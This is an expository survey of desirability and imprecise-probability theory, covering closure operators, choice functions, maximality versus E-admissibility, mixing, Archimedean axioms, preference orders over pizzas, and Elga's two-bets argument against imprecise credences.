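The upward closure also doesn't require the sum of two desirable gambles to be desirable. She could judge (1, −2) desirable as well and remain coherent, although (−1, 1) and (1, −2) sum to (0, −1). The gamble (−1, 1) requires the second state to have probability at least 1/2, and (1, −2) requires the first state to have probability at least 2/3. No probability distribution satisfies both, so her credal set is empty, even though she never offers to buy a gamble for more than she would sell it for. Miranda and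 Zaffalon do not regard an empty credal set as a defect. They instead attach a separate set of distributions to each gamble, namely those whose expectation for it is at least her buying price.

Someone could still try to sell her both gambles. The natural reply is that D describes what she would accept from her present position, and taking the first gamble changes that position, so she may no longer want the second. Miranda and Zaffalon say that D should change with the status quo, but they leave open how. Until someone settles this, the theory only describes single decisions. Even for single decisions, it can be very permissive. With the upward closure, the largest coherent set contains every gamble that gains in at least one state, and a subject with this set would buy any gamble for almost its highest payoff and sell it for slightly more than its lowest.

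For the Allais paradox, Miranda and Zaffalon give each gamble the price

0.4 × lowest payoff + 0.2 × middle payoff + 0.4 × highest payoff.

The four prices are 1, 0.96, 0.6 and 0.76, so f₁ beats f₂ and f₄ beats f₃. The gambles with a positive price, together with A_des, form a coherent set for the upward closure. This solution compares the prices of two gambles, whereas the linear theory compares gambles by whether their difference is desirable. The two methods agree when prices are linear but can disagree otherwise. The example proves that the usual choices are compatible with the axioms, but it does little to explain them, because the formula ignores the probabilities of the states, and exchanging 0.89 and 0.01 would leave the prices unchanged.

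A less drastic weakening of posi lets a subject add gambles but not rescale them. From (−2, 2) she can derive (−4, 4) but not (−1, 1). She also cannot accept the reverse gamble, (1, −1), because two copies of it and (−2, 2) sum to zero. Miranda and Zaffalon show that every maximal coherent set containing (−2, 2) must therefore contain (−1, 1). Her set lacks (−1, 1), so it is not an intersection of maximal sets, although it would be under posi. De Bock's main theorem is unaffected because its candidates need not be maximal.

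### Weighted averages and dominance

De Bock also suggests using the convex hull operator CH, described earlier, which adds weighted averages. It suits a subject with a limited budget, because an average of two gambles never risks a larger loss than the worse of the two. CH does not include rescaling. Even with A_des, (−1, 1) never yields (−2, 2), because an average of payoffs that are all at least −1 cannot be below −1.

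The convex hull also fails to make a better gamble desirable. Every gamble it derives from (−1, 1) and A_des, other than those in A_des itself, has the form

λ(−1, 1) + (1 − λ)(a, b), with 0 < λ ≤ 1 and a, b ≥ 0.

The first payoff is −λ + (1 − λ)a, which equals −1 only if λ = 1. The gamble is then (−1, 1) itself, so the hull does not contain (−1, 2), although this gamble pays more in the second state and the same in the first. The hull does contain gambles arbitrarily close to it, such as 0.99(−1, 1) + 0.01(0, 101) = (−0.99, 2). So (−1, 2) is a counterexample to Benavoli and colleagues' statement that the convex hull of A ∪ A_des always contains every gamble that improves on one of its members. The statement becomes true if we include zero and add all limits of gambles in the hull.

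This property, called dominance, needs no separate axiom under posi. If g is desirable and f pays at least as much in every state, then f is either g or the sum of g and a gamble in A_des. Without addition this argument fails, so Miranda and Zaffalon require dominance of every coherent set as a separate axiom. They consider this a mild requirement, since exchanging g for f can bring a gain but not a loss, and a subject can want that without wanting arbitrary sums. To make the convex hull satisfy dominance, we can define cl(A) as up(CH(A)), the set of all gambles that pay at least as much as some weighted average of gambles in A. This is also a closure operator, and it derives (−1, 2) from (−1, 1) but still not (−2, 2).

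Prices under the convex hull reward diversification. If the subject would buy f for α and g for β, then the average of f − α and g − β is desirable, so

L(½f + ½g) ≥ ½L(f) + ½L(g).

De Bock expects a connection with convex risk measures but does not work it out. In finance, these measures give the amount of capital needed to make a risky position acceptable.

### Classifiers

Miranda and Zaffalon ask how a subject could find, among so many operators, the one that describes her attitudes. One answer is to learn it from examples. Benavoli and colleagues build on work that fits a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two classes, to a record of gambles someone has accepted and rejected. The things are still gambles, and a gamble is desirable if the classifier puts it in the accepted class. Whatever the record, the classifier must accept the gambles that cannot lose and reject those that always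 lose.

To connect classifiers with closure operators, Benavoli and colleagues use rankings of gambles. Given a set A of accepted gambles, each ranking provides a test, which a gamble passes if it ranks at least as high as everything in A that ranks lowest. The closure of A then consists of the gambles that pass the tests for all the rankings, together with the compulsory ones. Suppose a subject accepts (0, 0), (−1, 2), (−0.5, 3) and (2, −1), and we rank gambles by their expectation under every possible distribution. Four of the resulting tests imply all the others:

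u ≥ −1, v ≥ −1, 2u + v ≥ 0 and u + 2v ≥ 0.

The last two tests describe a cone, as in the linear theory. The first two set a budget, since she never risks more than 1. The gamble (−2, 4), which is twice the gamble (−1, 2) that she accepts, passes the last two tests but fails the first.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that every closure operator satisfying dominance comes from some family of rankings. This result extends the separating hyperplane theorem that underlies credal sets, but in a much weaker form. The proof uses rankings with only two levels, one for the gambles in a given closed set and one for all others. Such rankings need not resemble expectations, or anything else that a subject might use to compare gambles.

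### Lotteries and horse lotteries

Without posi, the things no longer have to be objects that can be added. A lottery assigns a probability to each prize on a list, for example a holiday, an umbrella and a parking fine. De Bock calls a lottery desirable if the subject is willing to let it determine which prize she gets. If she is willing to play (0.4, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.9, 0.1), she should be willing to let a fair coin choose between them, which gives the lottery (0.2, 0.45, 0.35). Their sum is not a lottery, because its probabilities add up to 2. Lotteries form a convex space, in which weighted averages make sense, but not a vector space, so we can use CH but not posi. As with gambles, CH alone does not make improvements desirable. The modeller has to add the rule that a desirable lottery stays desirable when probability is moved from the fine to the holiday.

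A horse lottery is an act whose result in each state is a lottery over prizes. (The state might be which horse wins a race, where nobody knows the exact probabilities.) Horse lotteries also form a convex space, since we can average them state by state. De Bock's theory applies to them directly, with CH as the closure operator.

The older approach of Zaffalon and Miranda embeds horse lotteries in a vector space instead. With De Cooman's coin and two rewards, suppose H gives the better reward with probability 0.7 on heads and 0.2 on tails, and G gives it with probability 0.4 either way. Exchanging G for H changes the chance of the better reward by (0.3, −0.2). The chance of the worse reward changes by the opposite amounts, so we can leave it out. With more prizes, Zaffalon and Miranda also leave out one prize and record the changes for the others. By mixture independence, a preference for H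 over G depends only on the direction of H − G, so the subject's preferences correspond to a cone of desirable gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that incomplete preferences between horse lotteries are equivalent to sets of desirable gambles of this kind.

De Cooman accepts the mathematics but finds it somewhat arbitrary to single out one prize. The alternative is to use all prizes and work with the space of differences α(H − G), where α > 0. In each state, the entries of such a difference sum to zero, so the only constant gamble in this space is zero.

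The direct approach and the embedding represent different judgements. In the embedding, the things are differences between acts, and a difference is desirable if the subject prefers the first act to the second. She can use posi and everything that depends on it, but she has to accept mixture independence, which rules out the usual choices in the Allais paradox. In the direct approach, the things are the acts themselves, and an act is desirable if she is willing to take it. This requires only that she also be willing to take any mixture of such acts, but it does not record which of two acts she prefers. The things would have to be preferences to record that, as in the next section.

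### Polynomials and matrices

In other applications, the things do form a vector space and posi remains the operator, but the things are not gambles on a list of states. Polynomials are useful when a subject considers the order of repeated observations irrelevant, in which case she calls the observations exchangeable. For N coin tosses, only the number of heads m then matters. If a gamble pays g(m), and the coin has chance θ of landing heads, the expected payoff is

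p(θ) = Σ g(m) · (N choose m) · θᵐ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ, summing over m = 0, …, N.

The functions that multiply g(m) in this formula are called Bernstein polynomials. They form a basis for the polynomials of degree at most N, as *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) notes, so each such polynomial corresponds to exactly one g. Calling a polynomial desirable means the subject desires the corresponding gamble on the tosses. *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* emphasises that polynomials have no direct interpretation as bets. Nobody observes θ, so nobody could settle such a bet.

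For example, let a gamble on two tosses gain 1.1 if the results match and lose 0.9 if they differ. Its polynomial, (2θ − 1)² + 0.1, is positive for every θ, but this does not put the gamble in A_des, because a subject may be certain that the results differ, as she would be if she drew two cards without replacement from a pack of one red and one black card. Now suppose the two tosses belong to an exchangeable series of eleven. However many of the eleven are heads, two tosses picked at random match with probability at least 5/11. The expected payoff is then at least 1.1 × 5/11 − 0.9 × 6/11 = 1/110, so the gamble becomes compulsory even though its polynomial is the same.

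In *Quantum mechanics* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2016), the things are Hermitian matrices, which are square arrays of complex numbers with real eigenvalues. Each matrix represents a bet on the outcome of a measurement in a quantum experiment, and its eigenvalues are the possible payoffs. A matrix is desirable if the subject wants the bet. The nonzero matrices without negative eigenvalues form A_des, since they represent bets on which the subject cannot lose and might win.

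Let Z, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), be an even bet on a particle's vertical spin, and let X, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), be an even bet on its spin in a horizontal direction. Their sum has eigenvalues √2 and −√2, and represents an even bet on the spin in the direction halfway between the two. A subject who desires Z and X must therefore also desire a bet on a third measurement. The usual argument for adding gambles is that she could hold both at once, but it does not apply here because no one can measure both spins of the same particle at the same time. This makes using posi for matrices a more substantial assumption than using it for ordinary gambles.

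The three researchers derive all four postulates of quantum mechanics from such rules. In their account, the change of a quantum state after a measurement is a version of Bayes' rule. The partial trace, which gives the state of one part of a system, corresponds to marginalisation, and the tensor product, which combines separate systems, corresponds to independence.

### Which tools need more structure

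Natural extension, desirable sets and De Bock's main theorem apply to all these things without change. To define a lower prevision, or price, we must also be able to subtract a fixed amount from a thing, which requires a unit like the constant gamble 1. Lotteries have no such unit. For matrices, De Cooman notes that the identity matrix I can serve as the unit, since it yields 1 whatever the outcome. The price of a matrix G is then the supremum of the values α for which G − αI is desirable.

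Marginalisation means keeping only the gambles that depend on part of the state, such as whether it rains but not how warm it is. This requires states but no arithmetic. Miranda and Zaffalon show that marginalisation preserves coherence for every closure operator on gambles. By cl2, any gamble about rain that follows from the kept gambles also follows from all of D, so it was already in D and was kept. The same argument works for conditioning, which keeps the gambles that are zero outside an event.

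However, the conditional opinions cannot always be combined coherently. Suppose there are four states, and that a single gamble that loses in two or more of them implies every gamble, while otherwise cl is the upward closure. The subject can coherently desire (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Conditional on either the first two states or the last two, she then accepts a gamble that loses 1 in one state and gains 1 in the other. But the combined gamble (−1, 1, −1, 1) loses in two states, so accepting it would commit her to gambles that are certain to lose. Conglomerability fails here with only two cases, whereas under posi it could fail only with infinitely many. Miranda and Zaffalon take this as further evidence that conglomerability should be an axiom if people are to use conditioning to compute their future attitudes.

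Unconditional prices also determine less about conditional prices than they do in the linear theory. Suppose there are three states, and two subjects price every gamble at its middle payoff. The first desires the gambles in A_des and those whose middle payoff is positive. The second also desires the gambles that can win and whose middle payoff is zero. They agree on every price, and both give lower probability 1 to the event B that one of the first two states is true. But conditional on B, the first subject would take the gamble (1, −1) only if someone paid her at least 1, while the second would pay almost 1 for it. In the linear theory, they could disagree like this only if B had lower probability zero.

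Independence requires at least two variables and some form of conditioning. One variable is irrelevant to another if the subject's desirable gambles on the second are the same whichever value of the first she supposes. Symmetric independence requires this in both directions. This definition applies only to things that depend on a state, but the states need not be classical. *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* adds an abstract structure of events to a space of options, and this framework covers conditioning in both classical and quantum probability.

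For arbitrary things, De Bock relays a reviewer's suggestion to study uncertain things, which are maps from states to things. An example is the order "pepperoni if Arthur comes alone, margherita if he brings his children". Gambles are uncertain numbers, and horse lotteries are uncertain lotteries. Since uncertain things are also things, all the general results apply to them, and their dependence on a state makes marginalisation possible. Conditioning in the sense of called-off bets would still require a neutral thing to assign to the states outside the event, just as a called-off gamble pays zero there. For pizzas, "no pizza" might work, but one would have to decide whether leaving Arthur without food counts as neutral.

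## How do judgements of desirability lead to choices?

Most decisions are choices among several options, whereas the models so far describe which things, or sets of things, a person finds desirable. For two gambles u and v, it is easy to get from desirability to choice, because preferring v to u is the same as finding v − u desirable. It is harder when there are more than two options, and harder still when the options cannot be subtracted.

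A menu A is a finite, non-empty set of options. A rejection function R gives, for each menu, the set R(A) of options that the subject rules out, and the choice function C gives the rest, C(A) = A \ R(A). De Bock and de Cooman (2021) point out in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* that the name "choice function" is a little misleading. If C(A) contains three options, the subject has ruled out the others and is undecided about these three, rather than choosing all of them.

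### From desirable sets to rejected options

On De Bock and de Cooman's interpretation, the subject rejects u from a menu when she believes that the menu contains at least one option she strictly prefers to u. She need not be able to name it. Since she prefers v to u exactly when v − u is desirable, she believes that at least one of the differences v − u is desirable, which makes the set of these differences a desirable set. This gives the link that De Bock and de Cooman use in their 2019 paper:

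u ∈ R(A) if and only if { v − u : v ∈ A, v ≠ u } ∈ K.

We can also infer judgements of desirability from choices. Let B be a finite set of gambles that does not contain zero. Setting u = 0 and A = B ∪ {0} shows that B is in K exactly when the subject rejects the status quo when the gambles in B are also on offer. For finite sets, K and R therefore contain the same information, and one can infer desirable sets from a person's past choices, as Decadt and colleagues did with Roger's snooker bets.

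The axioms for K become rules about choice. By K1, the subject never rejects the only option on a menu, since the set of differences is then empty. By K2, an option she rejects from a menu stays rejected when the menu grows, because the set of differences grows too.

A less obvious rule is that removing a rejected option never makes another rejected option acceptable. Suppose she rejects both u and w from A. By De Bock's main theorem, K comes from a family of coherent sets D, each with its own preferences. Under every D, some option in A beats u. Because A is finite and the preferences contain no cycles, at least one of the options that beat u is itself unbeaten. That option cannot be w, because some option beats w under every D. So she still rejects u after w is removed, and the order in which she discards options does not matter. This can fail for infinite menus. From the menu of all sure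 gains below 1, she rejects every option because there is always a larger one.

### Two rules for the same probabilities

If the subject's beliefs take the form of a credal set, there are two well-known ways to choose. Maximality, which goes back to Peter Walley and Amartya Sen, rejects u if a single other option has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, rejects u unless some distribution in the set gives u the highest expectation on the menu, possibly tied. Writing P(u) for the expectation of u under P, the conditions for keeping u are:

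- maximality: for every v in A, there is a P in the credal set with P(u) ≥ P(v);
- E-admissibility: there is a P in the credal set with P(u) ≥ P(v) for every v in A.

Under maximality the distribution may change from one rival to the next. Under E-admissibility the same distribution must favour u against all of them.

Suppose the subject believes that the probability p of an event H lies between 0.2 and 0.8. She can abstain or take one of two bets. Bet 1 loses 10 if H happens and gains 15 otherwise. Bet 2 gains 15 if H happens and loses 10 otherwise.

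| Option | Expectation | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 15 − 25p | 10 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Bet 2 | 25p − 10 | −5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three options are maximal. Each bet is better than abstaining at one end of the interval and worse at the other, and the better of the two bets also differs between the ends. But abstaining is not E-admissible, because no value of p makes it the best option. Bet 1 is worth at least 2.5 when p is at most 0.5, and bet 2 is worth at least 2.5 when p is at least 0.5.

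The subject is undecided between the two bets rather than indifferent. If we raise both payoffs of bet 1 by 1, she prefers the improved bet to the original but is still undecided between it and bet 2. If she had been indifferent, she would now choose the improved bet 1.

When the credal set is closed, maximality and E-admissibility agree on every menu of two options, because with only one rival the two conditions for keeping u are the same. They disagree here only because the menu has three options. So even a complete list of the subject's pairwise preferences is not enough to determine whether she should reject abstaining. Levi saw this, and so did the statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. De Bock and de Cooman credit these three with the case for replacing pairwise preferences with choice functions. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*,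 the three start from a set of pairs of a probability and a utility, and call a choice function coherent if it keeps exactly the options that maximise expected utility for at least one pair. They found that such choices distinguish any two different sets of probabilities.

Pairwise preferences cannot do this. Suppose one subject is sure that p is either 0.2 or 0.8, and another thinks it may be anything in between. The expected difference between two gambles is lowest at one of the two ends, so the subjects have the same preferences between every pair of gambles. Now offer them bet 1, bet 2 and a sure gain of 3. The first subject rejects the sure gain, because one of the bets is worth 10 to her whichever value is correct. The second keeps it, because at p = 0.5 both bets are worth only 2.5. (Levi argued for E-admissibility only with convex sets of distributions, which would exclude the first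 subject's beliefs.)

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare both rules with a third, Γ-maximin, which chooses the option with the highest lower prevision. All three reduce to maximising expected utility when the credal set contains a single distribution. In the example, each bet has a lower prevision of −5, so Γ-maximin selects abstaining, which E-admissibility rules out.

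Γ-maximin does not fit the link between rejection and desirability. It rejects bet 1 in favour of abstaining, so the reverse of bet 1 would have to be desirable. But the reverse, which gains 10 on H and loses 15 otherwise, has a lower prevision of −10, so Γ-maximin also rejects it, and bet 1 would have to be desirable. The two bets sum to zero, so these rejections do not express strict preferences that obey D1 to D3. One can still recommend Γ-maximin as a policy for cautious people.

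The cautious policy has some merit, because E-admissibility rules out abstaining even though neither bet is sure to be an improvement. If the subject takes bet 1 and p is 0.8, her expectation is −5 and she would have done better to abstain. When she rejects an option, she judges only that it is not the best on the menu, so the option she ends up with may be worse. Someone might reasonably want an option that is never best and never bad, but she cannot pick it using C(A) alone.

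### The two models K

Both maximality and E-admissibility are special cases of desirable sets. Let L be the lower prevision of the credal set. The matching models are

- for maximality, K_L = { A : some f in A has L(f) > 0 };
- for E-admissibility, K_E = { A : for every P in the credal set, some f in A has P(f) > 0 }.

In the first case, substituting the differences v − u into the definition of K_L shows that the subject rejects u when L(v − u) > 0 for some v. That v then has a higher expectation than u under every distribution. In the second case, she rejects u when, under each distribution, some v has a higher expectation than u, possibly a different v for each, so u is best under none of them.

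Both models contain the same single-element sets, those {f} with L(f) > 0. The set {bet 1, bet 2} is in K_E but not in K_L. In terms of De Bock's theorem, K_L is conjunctive because it needs only one candidate, the set of gambles with a positive lower prevision. K_E has one candidate for each distribution P, the set of gambles with a positive expectation under P. A subject who uses K_E reasons as if one of these distributions were correct, while a subject who uses K_L commits only to the preferences on which all of them agree.

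De Bock and de Cooman restrict A_des to gambles with a positive infimum, because the gamble (0, 1) has expectation zero if the second state has probability zero. As a result, both rules may keep an option even though another gives at least as high a reward in every state and a higher one in some state. Many authors remove such options, but De Bock and de Cooman treat this as an optional later step.

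### Mixing

The condition that separates the two models is the mixing property, which Seidenfeld and his co-authors proposed for choice functions. In terms of desirable sets:

If B ∈ K and A ⊆ B ⊆ posi(A), then A ∈ K.

In other words, we may drop from a desirable set any gamble that is a positive combination of the gambles we keep. Every K_E has this property because, as we saw, a sum of gambles has a positive expectation only if at least one of its terms does. But a sum can have a positive lower prevision even when none of its terms does. For example, bet 1 and bet 2 add up to a sure gain of 5, yet each has a lower prevision of −5.

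For the two bets, mixing decides the matter without any help from the subject's beliefs:

1. The sure gain (5, 5) is in A_des, so K4 puts {(5, 5)} in K.
2. By K2, the set {bet 1, bet 2, (5, 5)} is in K as well.
3. Since (5, 5) is the sum of the two bets, mixing lets us remove it, which leaves {bet 1, bet 2} in K.

Even a subject who knows nothing at all about H must then reject abstaining, which K1 to K5 alone do not require.

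One argument for mixing appeals to randomisation. Suppose the subject can toss a fair coin to decide between the bets. On a linear utility scale, this option is worth ½(−10, 15) + ½(15, −10) = (2.5, 2.5), which beats abstaining in both states. When the menu includes the coin toss, abstaining is therefore impermissible under maximality too, but it becomes permissible again when the coin toss is removed. Mixing rules out this reversal by requiring that any option the subject rejects from a menu with randomised mixtures also be rejected when only the original options are available.

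Maximality and E-admissibility agree when the credal set is closed and convex and the menu contains all mixtures of its options. Schervish and colleagues showed that if the credal set is not closed, pairwise comparison can fail to distinguish the two criteria even when the menu contains all these mixtures.

An opponent of mixing can resist the argument from randomisation. The coin toss is attractive because it removes the subject's exposure to p, but without a coin she has to bet one way or the other, and her evidence gives her no reason to think that either bet is favourable.

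De Bock and de Cooman find a different argument in Seidenfeld's example about irrelevant information. A doctor in Brussels can give a patient one of two treatments, and the outcome of each depends on the patient's medical condition. The doctor could also pay a small fee to learn the weather at the South Pole and let it determine the treatment. If the weather is irrelevant to the patient's condition, paying seems unreasonable. Seidenfeld therefore requires that the doctor always reject the weather-dependent option when both treatments are also available, however small the fee. This is again an "or" judgement, since the doctor may be unable to tell which of the two treatments is better.

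To test the requirement on the two bets, let snow at the South Pole have probability ½ and be independent of H under every distribution in the credal set. The new option is to take bet 1 if it snows and bet 2 if it does not, for a fee of ε. Its expectation is 2.5 − ε for every p. Under E-admissibility, the subject rejects it for any positive fee, because for every p at least one of the plain bets is worth at least 2.5. Under maximality, she keeps it as long as the fee is at most 7.5, because up to that fee neither plain bet is better for every p. With a fee of 5, for example, she would still consider the option, although its expectation is −2.5 for every p.

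De Bock and de Cooman prove that, for a single distribution, Seidenfeld's requirement is equivalent to ordinary independence. For a single lower prevision it is far more demanding, because if the weather event and its complement both have positive lower probability, the subject can meet it only if she has an exact probability for the patient's condition. Someone who wants both imprecise beliefs and this form of irrelevance therefore has a reason to use sets of distributions and E-admissibility. De Bock and de Cooman suggest that one might argue for mixing in this way.

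But the weather report helps the undecided bettor in the same way as the coin toss, by spreading her risk over both bets. Someone who values such a hedge when probabilities are imprecise will not accept that irrelevant information must be worthless, so the example is unlikely to persuade a firm opponent of mixing. The example has force because its fee of 7.5 is a lot to pay for a coin toss.

### Totality and the Archimedean property

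Mixing is one of several requirements that we can add to K1 to K5. Each restricts the candidates that represent K, and some turn the candidates into familiar objects.

Totality requires that {f, −f} be in K for every nonzero gamble f. Every candidate then contains f or −f, so it is a maximal set. Its preferences form a strict total order, in which one of any two different gambles is preferred to the other. The subject may still not know which order is right. Totality implies mixing. For instance, if a maximal candidate contained neither bet 1 nor bet 2, it would contain both of their reverses, which sum to a sure loss of 5.

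Mixing on its own allows ties. With finitely many states, it leads to lexicographic probabilities, which are lists of distributions in order of priority. One compares two gambles by their expectations under the first distribution, using the second only if those are tied, the third only if the tie remains, and so on. For the earlier subject, who cared about states b and c only when nothing was at stake on state a, the first distribution assigns probability 1 to a, and the second assigns 1/3 to b and 2/3 to c.

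No single real-valued expectation captures her attitude to a, since any gain there, however small, outweighs any loss elsewhere. An Archimedean property excludes attitudes of this kind. De Cooman describes its purpose as making sure that the scale of real numbers is rich enough to represent the subject's choices. The version in De Bock and de Cooman's 2019 paper is

for every A in K, there is an ε > 0 such that { f − ε : f ∈ A } is in K.

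If at least one gamble in A is desirable, at least one must remain desirable after the subject pays some small fixed fee. In the betting example, {bet 1, bet 2} meets this condition in K_E for every fee below 2.5. The lexicographic subject violates it because she desires (0, −1, 1), but any fee brings a loss in state a, which she will not accept for any gain in b or c.

With this property, the candidates correspond to lower previsions, and the set of lower previsions is closed. De Bock and de Cooman later concluded that the property is slightly too strong and renamed it strong Archimedeanity. For example, suppose a subject is certain that a coin favours heads, but can give no bound on how strongly. She desires the even bet (1, −1), whose expectation is positive for every p above ½. She knows that she could pay some fee for the bet, but not which, because p may be so close to ½ that any given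 fee exceeds the expectation. Her beliefs correspond to a set of expectations that is not closed. De Bock has since found weaker axioms that allow such beliefs, and De Bock and de Cooman now use "Archimedean" for exactly those K that come from a non-empty set of lower previsions, closed or not.

The table lists the results for finite menus. In each case K corresponds to a non-empty set of the objects in the right-hand column. The subject rejects an option exactly when something on the menu beats it according to every object in the set.

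| Added to coherence | Objects that represent K |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Strict partial orders, from coherent sets of desirable gambles |
| Totality | Strict total orders, from maximal sets |
| Mixing | Lexicographic probabilities |
| Archimedean property | Lower previsions |
| Archimedean property and mixing | Expectations |

Maximality corresponds to a single lower prevision, and E-admissibility to the last row. When the set in that row has one member, E-admissibility reduces to expected utility. De Cooman extended these characterisations from gambles to more general vector spaces of options, including those derived from horse lotteries, for which Seidenfeld and his co-authors had already characterised E-admissibility.

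Totality and the Archimedean property cannot be combined if there are at least two states. Totality requires {f, −f} to be in the model for every nonzero gamble f. For any lower prevision L and any gamble g that is not constant, let f = g − L(g). Then f is nonzero, but L(f) = 0 and L(−f) ≤ 0, so K_L does not contain {f, −f}.

Both choice rules also appear in work on artificial intelligence. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use them to model a person's choices, from which an AI assistant learns her conflicting utilities. They show that a rational person forced to rank options she cannot compare will look error-prone to the assistant. They also use lexicographic utilities to give shutdown instructions strict priority over the assistant's other tasks.

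### Options that cannot be subtracted

The link between K and R relied on the difference v − u, which has no meaning for pizzas. It is also of little use for money gambles on a nonlinear scale, where preferring v to u need not be the same as wanting v − u. In both cases we can take the preferences themselves as the things. Let O be any set of options, and let T consist of all ordered pairs (x, y) of options, where (x, y) is desirable if the subject prefers x to y. De Bock uses the following rules:

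- A_not contains the pairs (x, x), since nobody prefers an option to itself;
- A_des is empty;
- cl is transitive closure, which adds (x, z) whenever a chain of preferences leads from x to z.

A coherent D is then a strict partial order on O. It cannot contain both (x, y) and (y, x), because together they imply (x, x). A desirable set contains at least one correct preference, and the link to choice no longer needs subtraction:

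the subject rejects y from A if and only if { (x, y) : x ∈ A, x ≠ y } ∈ K.

Suppose De Bock remembers that Arthur prefers one of two olive pizzas, pepperoni and olives (x) or chicken and olives (z), to a margherita (y), but not which one. This memory makes the set {(x, y), (z, y)} desirable, so De Bock can reject margherita from the menu {x, y, z}. The natural extension has two minimal candidates, {(x, y)} and {(z, y)}. Neither set is in K, because the pair in each is missing from the other. If the restaurant runs out of chicken, De Bock can therefore no longer reject margherita, and the same holds if it runs out of pepperoni instead. The example of the two bets and abstaining has the same pattern, but this one needs no probabilities or arithmetic.

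To require that Arthur have a preference between any two different pizzas, we add all the sets {(x, y), (y, x)} with x ≠ y to K. De Bock shows that this is exactly what total orders need:

A collection K of finite sets of preferences can be represented by a non-empty set of strict total orders if and only if K is 2-coherent, with the axioms restricted to finite sets, and K contains the set {(x, y), (y, x)} for all x ≠ y.

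The short proof applies the earlier theorem for finite sets. Since transitive closure is pairwise and finitary, 2-coherence gives a representation by strict partial orders. K contains all the extra sets exactly when each of these orders shares an element with each set, which means every order ranks every two options.

The extra sets lead to new conclusions about Arthur. For example, {(x, z), (z, y)} is now in K, which means that he prefers x to z or z to y. If he does not prefer x to z, he prefers z to x. He also prefers x or z to y, and if it is x that he prefers to y, he prefers z to y by transitivity. Without totality this does not follow, because the candidate {(x, y)} contains neither pair.

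Surprisingly, perhaps, none of these new conclusions ever changes which options De Bock can reject. Suppose that, without totality, K does not lead to the rejection of u from A. Then some candidate D contains no preference for anything in A over u. Add to D a preference for u over every other option in A. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would have to lead from some v in A back to u, and D would then already contain (v, u) by transitivity. A standard theorem allows us to extend the result to a total order. The total order includes D, so it still fits every judgement in K, and it places u above the rest of the menu. Hence u survives with totality too. ∎

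For gambles, the same argument fails at the step where we add preferences. Ranking abstaining above both bets would make their reverses desirable, and these add up to a sure loss. Totality therefore forces someone without any opinions to reject abstaining, whereas it has no effect on the choice of a pizza. Complete preferences are a substantial assumption about choice only when combined with the rule for adding gambles.

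The pizza example also shows that we can infer less about K from choices here than we can for gambles. De Bock's K with totality and the K without it lead to the same rejections from every menu, but only one of them contains {(x, z), (z, y)}. That set compares different options with different rivals, so no single menu can test whether it belongs to K. For gambles, every finite set that does not contain zero is a possible list of rivals to the status quo, so a single menu can test whether it belongs to K.

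Ordered pairs can also accommodate the usual choices in the Allais paradox. Let the options be gambles in money, and let A_des contain (f, g) whenever f pays at least as much as g in every state and more in at least one. If cl is transitive closure, a subject can prefer f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃ without contradiction. Together with the compulsory preference for f₂ over f₄, these preferences put the four gambles in the order f₁, f₂, f₄, f₃. However, transitivity and dominance alone constrain attitudes to risk very little. A preference between two gambles no longer has any consequences for their mixtures or for the same gambles at different stakes, unless the modeller adds further inferences to cl.

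De Bock presents ordered pairs as an illustration and leaves most of their theory open, including whether choice functions and coherent collections K can be connected as closely for arbitrary things as they are for gambles. The example above rules out a one-to-one correspondence with all such K, so one would have to consider only desirable sets whose pairs share the same second option, or find axioms that determine the remaining sets from these. The 2020 paper on sets of strict partial orders, mentioned earlier, approaches the problem by starting from choice. Nobody has yet worked out which additional axioms would replace mixing or the Archimedean property when the options cannot be added or scaled.

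## Is it irrational to act on incomplete judgements?

A subject who is undecided between several options still has to take one of them. The seemingly natural rule that she may take any option she has not rejected can have odd results when she makes several choices in a row. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses one such result to argue that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for every proposition. Different people may perhaps settle on different exact probabilities, since Elga does not claim that the evidence always singles out one number.

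### Two bets in a row

Elga uses the two bets from the previous section. Bet 1 loses 10 if H is true and gains 15 otherwise, and bet 2 swaps these payoffs. Someone offers the subject bet 1, waits for her answer, and then immediately offers her bet 2. She knows in advance that this will happen, she cares only about money (on a linear scale), and her opinion about H stays the same throughout. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, which she forgoes if she refuses both. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets.

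A subject whose probability for H is exactly p never refuses both bets, because she refuses bet 1 only if p is at least 0.6 and bet 2 only if p is at most 0.4. But suppose again that she believes only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Each bet then has a positive expectation for some values of p and a negative one for others, so maximality and E-admissibility both allow her to refuse bet 1 and then bet 2.

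Defenders of imprecise probabilities could add a rule that forbids this. The simplest is to bet as if p were the midpoint of its interval. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.5, it is also too thin to justify paying up to 50, and no more, for a ticket worth 100 if H is true. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adds Sarah Moss's observation that betting by midpoints need not match any exact probabilities. In the earlier football example, the midpoints for a win, a draw and a loss are 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24. The subject would therefore sell tickets on all three results for slightly more than 23/24 in total and be certain to pay out 1.

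Another proposal is that her beliefs change when she acts. By refusing bet 1, she discards the values of p below 0.6, so she will then want bet 2. But she has learned nothing about H. Elga compares her to someone who chooses a rain poncho over a suede jacket and becomes confident that it will rain merely because he has put on the poncho.

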